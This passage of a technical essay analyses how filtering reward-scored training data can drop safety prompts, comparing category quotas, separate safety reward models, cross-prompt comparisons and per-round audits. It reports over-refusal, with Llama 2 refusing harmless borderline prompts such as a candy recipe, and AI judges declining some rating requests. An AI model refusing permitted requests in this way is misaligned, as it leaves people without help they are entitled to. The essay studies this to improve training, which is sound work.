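The protocol records prompt coverage, but the paper and its appendices don't report how many prompts kept at least one response after selection, either overall or by category. Each prompt has only four responses, so the 454 selected responses must come from at least 114 of the 378 prompts, and as many as 264 prompts could have none. A more realistic estimate assumes that scores are normally distributed and that half of their variance is between prompts. Keeping the highest-scoring 30% of responses would then remove all four responses to about 41% of prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski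 acknowledge that selecting across prompts changes which groups of prompts the data represents.

Later datasets in the same series don't fill the gap. Raters for HelpSteer2 had instructions to flag unsafe content, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes filtering out tasks with potentially unsafe prompts or responses. AI judges can also refuse to rate sensitive material. In the Poolwise experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 70 of 55,536 rating requests, and all 70 refusals were on HelpSteer2.

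To apply Poolwise to safety, researchers would need a pool with labeled safety prompts and a rating scale on which a sound refusal can earn full marks. Raters should judge each response separately, not just against another response to the same prompt. If safety responses then got ratings as high as ordinary responses but lower reward scores, the difference in reward scores would be an error. Researchers should also publish each category's retention rate alongside its average rating.

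## How can a filter keep low-scoring categories?

The simplest remedy is to rank responses within each category and keep the same top fraction of each. This stops score gaps between categories from affecting how much of each is kept, without retraining the reward model. It doesn't help if the reward model scores a harmful answer higher than a refusal of the same request. Fixing that requires a different reward model.

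### Three rules on one small pool

Suppose a pool has six prompts with two responses each, and a developer wants to keep six of the 12 responses. An asterisk marks a bad response.

| Prompt | Scores | Top six overall | Best response per prompt | Top half of each category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 3.0, 2.6 | both | first | both |
| Ordinary 2 | 2.4, 1.8 | both | first | first |
| Ordinary 3 (unclear) | 0.9*, 0.5* | none | first | none |
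| Ordinary 4 | 2.2, 1.0 | both | first | first |
| Safety 1 | 0.2, −0.6 | none | first | both |
| Safety 2 | −0.9*, −1.4* | none | first | none |

The global ranking keeps six good responses but no safety prompts. Taking the best response to each prompt keeps all six prompts, including the two that have only bad responses. The category quota (the last column) drops those two prompts and keeps four ordinary responses and two safety responses, all good.

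If the reward model scored every safety response 3 points higher, the global ranking would keep the same six responses as the quota. The selections under the other two rules would not change.

Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt preserves the original mix of categories exactly and needs no category labels. However, where the model often fails, even the best response can be bad. In the safety comparisons that Meta collected for *Llama 2*, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Keeping the better response from each pair would therefore have kept an unsafe one 35% of the time. Sampling more responses per prompt should lower that figure but would take more computation.

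### Percentile cuts within each category

To apply a category quota, a developer labels each prompt with a category and chooses a fraction q to keep. For each category g, they find the score t_g that a fraction q of its responses reach, and keep a response if

r(x, y) ≥ t_g.

Adding a constant to all of a category's scores shifts t_g by the same amount, so the filter keeps the same responses. It also keeps the same responses if the scores are all multiplied by a positive constant. A percentile cut therefore also protects a category whose scores are less spread out, which subtracting the category's average would not do.

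In the two-category illustration with a gap of 1 standard deviation, one response per prompt and 30% retention, the separate cut-offs are 0.524 for ordinary requests and −0.476 for safety prompts. The filter keeps 270 ordinary requests and 30 safety prompts, compared with 293 and 7 under a single cut-off.

A quota treats the whole gap between categories as scoring error. If that is wrong, the quota lowers the average quality of the kept data, but only slightly when the category is small. For example, if the scores measure quality exactly and safety responses really are 1 standard deviation worse, the quota lowers average quality by about 0.04 standard deviations. If the whole gap is a scoring offset instead, the quota raises average quality by about 0.03 standard deviations. In both cases, it raises the safety share from 2.4% to 10%.

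A quota keeps the differences between prompts within each category, whereas reference centering removes the differences between all prompts. An unclear laundry question is still ranked against clear ones and will usually be filtered out. A quota should therefore preserve much of the useful information that centering discarded in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, although they didn't test category quotas.

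A quota for each category also leaves score offsets between prompts within the category. If half of the safety prompts have no gap and half have a gap of 2, about 94% of the responses kept under a 30% quota for the whole category come from the half with no gap. Smaller categories would fix this, but their cut-offs are less reliable. The estimated 30% cut-off has a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations with 100 independent responses and about 0.42 with ten. This error matters if the developer reuses the cut-off on a new batch instead of ranking each batch separately.

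Some related designs do not use a general list of topics. CoT-Self-Instruct selected prompts by comparing them within small groups, and Selene Mini used a separate cut-off for each dataset.

### Labels and the target mix

A quota works only as well as its category labels. Suppose a classifier recognizes 80 of the 100 safety prompts and puts the other 20 among the ordinary requests. The quota keeps 24 of the 80, but only one or two of the 20 pass the cut-off for ordinary requests, so about 25 safety prompts remain instead of 30.

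Labeling too many prompts as safety-related can do more damage. Suppose the classifier finds all 100 safety prompts but also adds 40 harmless questions that sound dangerous, and these score as well as ordinary requests. The category now has 140 prompts and 42 places. The harmless questions fill about 22 of them, leaving 20 for the real safety prompts. A separate category for borderline questions would prevent this.

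The developer also has to choose how much of each category the training data should contain. The original mix is an obvious default, but it may not be the best one. Meta tested different mixes for *Llama 2* by holding the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raising the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000, or 10% of the total. As the safety data increased, the average safety score improved and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

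Unnecessary refusals also became more common. When trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of prompts in the helpfulness test set, but far more of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Average scores alone would not have shown Meta this increase, so a developer who sets a quota should test the trained model on both harmful and borderline prompts.

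### A separate reward model for safety

A quota can't correct how a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example, the reward model penalized harm only weakly, so best-of-n selected a harmful answer over a refusal. A quota that keeps one response to that prompt would do the same. Because the quota guarantees places for the category, it could put more harmful answers into the training data than a single cut-off would.

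One solution is to score safety prompts with a reward model trained for that purpose. Meta combined its separate safety and helpfulness models during PPO with this rule:

- Use the safety score if the prompt has a safety tag or if the safety score is below 0.15.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

For example, a response to an ordinary request with a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.7 gets a combined score of 0.8. If its safety score were 0.1, its combined score would be 0.1. A response to a tagged prompt gets its safety score even when that score is high. Meta then transformed and rescaled the combined scores to make training more stable.

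Meta used the value of 0.15 to choose which score to use, not to discard data. A developer who wanted to filter across prompts could divide them as Meta did, ranking safety prompts with the safety model and the others with the helpfulness model, and set a separate cut-off for each group. Applying one cut-off to the combined scores would bring back the original problem, because the two models have different scales.

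Meta's accuracy figures give modest support for separate models:

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's safety pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety pairs with one response significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta's helpfulness pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |

The safety model is only slightly better than the helpfulness model on safety pairs, perhaps because Meta included some safety comparisons in the helpfulness model's training data. Its advantage could be larger over a reward model trained without safety data. This approach also requires the developer to collect safety comparisons, train and run a second model, and tag the prompts.

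OpenAI used explicit rules for a similar purpose. In a simplified example from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, when a request calls for a firm refusal, a response with a short apology and a statement of inability to comply earns 7 points. Each fault, such as judgemental language, deducts 1 point, and a refusal that contains disallowed content gets the lowest score, 1. OpenAI fitted its safety score to rankings based on such points. Adding the safety score to the helpfulness score can change which response to a prompt scores highest, which quotas can't do.

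### When the whole category has bad responses

Even when the responses to each prompt are ranked correctly, a quota can force bad examples into the data. If the current model answers 90 of the 100 safety prompts harmfully on every attempt, a quota of 30 safety prompts has to include at least 20 with harmful answers. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum standard for every kept response and leaving the quota unfilled when too few responses meet it.

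The minimum should come from judgements of actual responses, since a raw score has no natural zero. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* set its boundary for harmful prompts at −3 after manual inspection of many samples. Harmful responses consistently scored below −4, while harmless or neutral ones scored around −2 to 1. The paper used this boundary to evaluate models, but a developer could set a filter's minimum in the same way.

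Such a boundary can still miss many bad responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but a minimum score of 0.15 would remove only 55% of all the unsafe responses. A higher minimum would remove more of them, but also more safe responses.

Rewriting can fill the places that a minimum standard leaves empty. Meta did this for the Llama 2 chat model with a method called context distillation:

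1. Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a prompt designed to provoke harm.
2. The model wrote a new response.
3. The safety reward model scored the new response and the original.
4. If the new response scored higher, Meta trained the model on it without the added instruction.

The method considerably raised the scores of responses that started low. It could make good responses worse, because the model sometimes became vague and dwelt on generic concerns. Meta therefore kept a rewrite only if it scored higher than the original. Both responses answer the same prompt, so an offset can't affect that choice. In the six-prompt example, a rewrite could supply a good response to Safety 2. But a rewrite can score higher than the original and still be poor, so it should also have to meet the minimum standard.

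### Training on comparisons between prompts

Developers can also try to make the scores comparable in the first place. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes asking judges to compare responses to different prompts. The loss keeps its usual form:

loss = −ln σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)).

Here y₁ answers prompt x₁, y₂ answers prompt x₂, and the judge preferred y₁. The two offsets no longer cancel.

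The earlier reward model scored a good safety response −3.0 and poor laundry advice 1.0, so it predicts only a 1.8% chance that a judge prefers the safety response. If a judge does prefer it, the loss is 4.02, and training strongly pushes the safety score up and the laundry score down. Raising the safety scores by 5 points would cut the loss to 0.31. If there are enough comparisons to connect all the prompts, they determine the scores except for a constant shared by the whole pool, which matters only for an absolute cut-off.

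The same paper argues that judges also make fewer mistakes on these comparisons, because responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, and larger differences are easier to judge. In the paper's worked example, which assumes normally distributed quality, a judge labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If quality varied as much between prompts as within them, the same formula would give 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs.

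The researchers tested the idea with existing reward models as simulated judges. They trained small reward models on 40,000 comparisons of responses from six language models, using the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's data. They then used each one to pick the best of 500 responses per prompt. Cross-prompt comparisons gave better results than same-prompt ones. The advantage was large when the two responses to each prompt had similar scores, but mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten.

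This is evidence of better ranking within prompts, since offsets don't affect best-of-n. It doesn't show that the scores became comparable between categories. Any unfair gap in the simulated judges' scores would also pass to the new reward models. A human judge would need a clear standard for deciding whether a refusal is better than an answer about laundry. That standard might be how close each response comes to the best possible response to its own prompt.

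Random pairing would also change what the reward model learns about safety. If 10% of the prompts are safety prompts, about 1,800 of 10,000 random cross-prompt pairs compare a safety response with an ordinary one. Only about 100 compare two safety responses, and almost none of those share a prompt. With same-prompt pairing, about 1,000 pairs would compare two responses to the same safety prompt. Those comparisons directly teach the reward model whether to prefer a refusal, so a developer would probably want a mixture of same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs.

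Correcting a single gap between two categories might need far fewer comparisons and no retraining. The developer could ask judges to compare safety responses with ordinary ones, then find the constant that, when added to every safety score, makes the Bradley-Terry formula fit their choices. If the corrected probabilities are typically near 0.3 or 0.7, about 200 comparisons would give the constant a standard error of about 0.15 points, compared with a gap of 2.9 points on HH-RLHF.

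### Removing prompt-template bias

Another approach is to learn how much to subtract from each prompt's scores. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a paper on training a family of chat models, warns that a high reward doesn't reliably indicate a good response unless you also consider the prompt and task. Its remedy during PPO is to compare each response with one reference response to the same prompt.

In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead trained the reward model to predict the amount to subtract. They had noticed that models trained with reinforcement learning came to prefer one format whatever the user asked for. If the training responses to requests for technical articles all look like technical articles, the reward model can link a high offset for those prompts to the format itself. It may then score a technical article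 above an advertisement even when the user asked for an advertisement.

Their method, Prompt Bias Calibration (PBC), adds a small layer that reads the prompt and predicts C, the average score of its responses. For each training pair, it adds this penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

0.05 × [(r(x, y_chosen) − C)² + (r(x, y_rejected) − C)²].

The penalty is smallest when C is halfway between the two scores. In later training, the developers use the adjusted score r(x, y) − C. For the laundry question, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, C would be 1.5 and the adjusted scores would be 0.5 and −0.5. For safety scores of −3.0 and −4.0, C would be −3.5 and the adjusted scores would again be 0.5 and −0.5.

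As a side effect, the penalty pulls the chosen and rejected scores toward each other. If every judge prefers the same response, the Bradley-Terry loss alone would widen the gap indefinitely. With the penalty as printed, the gap stops growing at about 2.1 points, which corresponds to an 89% predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred.

Wang and colleagues tested PBC on a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats. The formats' average scores moved closer together, and technical articles lost most of their unusually large advantage. In separate experiments on general data, they trained reward models and used them to fine-tune Llama 2 7B with PPO. The last column of the table shows a version that also removes the effect of response length.

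| Test | Ordinary reward model | PBC | PBC with length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: chat pairs | 89.7% | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| Reward model: difficult chat pairs | 41.9% | 34.4% | 45.4% |
| Reward model: safety pairs | 31.3% | 34.4% | 28.7% |
| Reward model: reasoning pairs | 52.2% | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| Trained model: general knowledge (MMLU) | 43.8 | 43.8 | 45.9 |
| Trained model: reading (DROP) | 29.5 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
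| Trained model: conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.67 |

PBC alone made the reward model much worse on chat pairs and didn't consistently improve the trained model. The version with length correction did better, but its gains can't be credited solely to removing prompt bias. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the added constraints reduce the reward model's accuracy.

Equal averages aren't enough, as the results on safety pairs show. All three reward models preferred the wrong response in more than half of these pairs, which is worse than guessing. A category quota based on any of them would keep safety prompts but tend to pair them with the wrong responses.

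Wang and colleagues didn't test PBC for filtering across prompts. Using it that way would be risky because, like reference centering, it removes real differences in quality along with the offset.

### Training on user satisfaction

*WildReward* describes a reward model that learns from how satisfied users seem, which gives each response its own label. The researchers used an AI model to read each user's next message in a large set of real conversations and sort the reactions into explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. After excluding most of the unclear cases, they had about 186,000 responses labeled from 1 to 4.

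The reward model predicts three probabilities, that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

r(x, y) = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The loss penalizes each probability that disagrees with the label, so lowering all the scores for one prompt would change the loss, as it does when a reward model learns from ratings.

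To test whether scores were comparable across prompts, the researchers took 948 responses from conversations held out of training and labeled each user's reaction as positive or negative. They then measured how often a randomly chosen response with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction, where the two usually answered different prompts. The WildReward models did clearly better than reward models trained on same-prompt pairs.

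That test favors them because its labels came from the same source and labeling process as their training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested the larger model on HelpSteer, where people rated helpfulness directly. The responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range for the six main reward models they compared. Training for comparability gave it no visible advantage there.

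The original paper also used WildReward scores to improve Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with ArmoRM scores. But the researchers paired the best and worst responses to each prompt, so the result doesn't depend on whether scores are comparable across prompts.

User satisfaction is a particularly poor guide to refusals, because users sometimes complain about correct ones. The researchers found and corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints, or 0.3% of the dataset, then tested how the corrections affected the smaller WildReward model. The table shows its accuracy on safety pairs where refusing was right and those where answering was right.

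| Training data | Refusing is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the extra positive labels | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without the corrected refusal labels | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The extra positive labels came from unclear reactions that appeared near positive ones in the same conversation. Without the corrected refusal labels, the reward model almost always favored answering. Oddly, removing both sets of labels did less damage than removing only the corrections, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of these results. Still, the results are a strong reason to check safety labels separately, even when those labels are a tiny part of the data.

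### Checking each round

Whichever method they use, developers should count prompts and kept responses by category before and after every round. For the illustration with a gap of 1 standard deviation and one response per prompt, the record would look like this:

| Category | Before the round | Kept by a single cut | Kept by category quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 900 | 293 (32.5%) | 270 (30%) |
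| Safety prompts | 100 | 7 (7%) | 30 (30%) |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |

Some variation around the overall 30% is normal. If a single cut affected all categories equally, it would usually keep between about 21 and 39 safety prompts, so seven is far outside the normal range.

When a filter has several conditions, the developer should record the counts after each one. In RIP, for example, these counts show that the length condition alone removed nearly all the unsafe prompts. The developer should count distinct prompts as well as responses, because 30 safety responses could all answer the same four prompts. If later rounds reuse the surviving prompts, the developer should also compare the counts with the original pool, because keeping 30% of a category in each of three rounds leaves only 2.7% of it.

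Someone should read a random sample of the kept safety responses and label each as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer, because counts don't show whether the filter is keeping the wrong responses. If a sample of 30 from a large set contains no harmful answers, the true rate is probably below 10%, which may still be too high. The developer should repeat these checks whenever the reward model, the language model or the source of prompts changes, since the same cut-off can then keep a very different share of the data.
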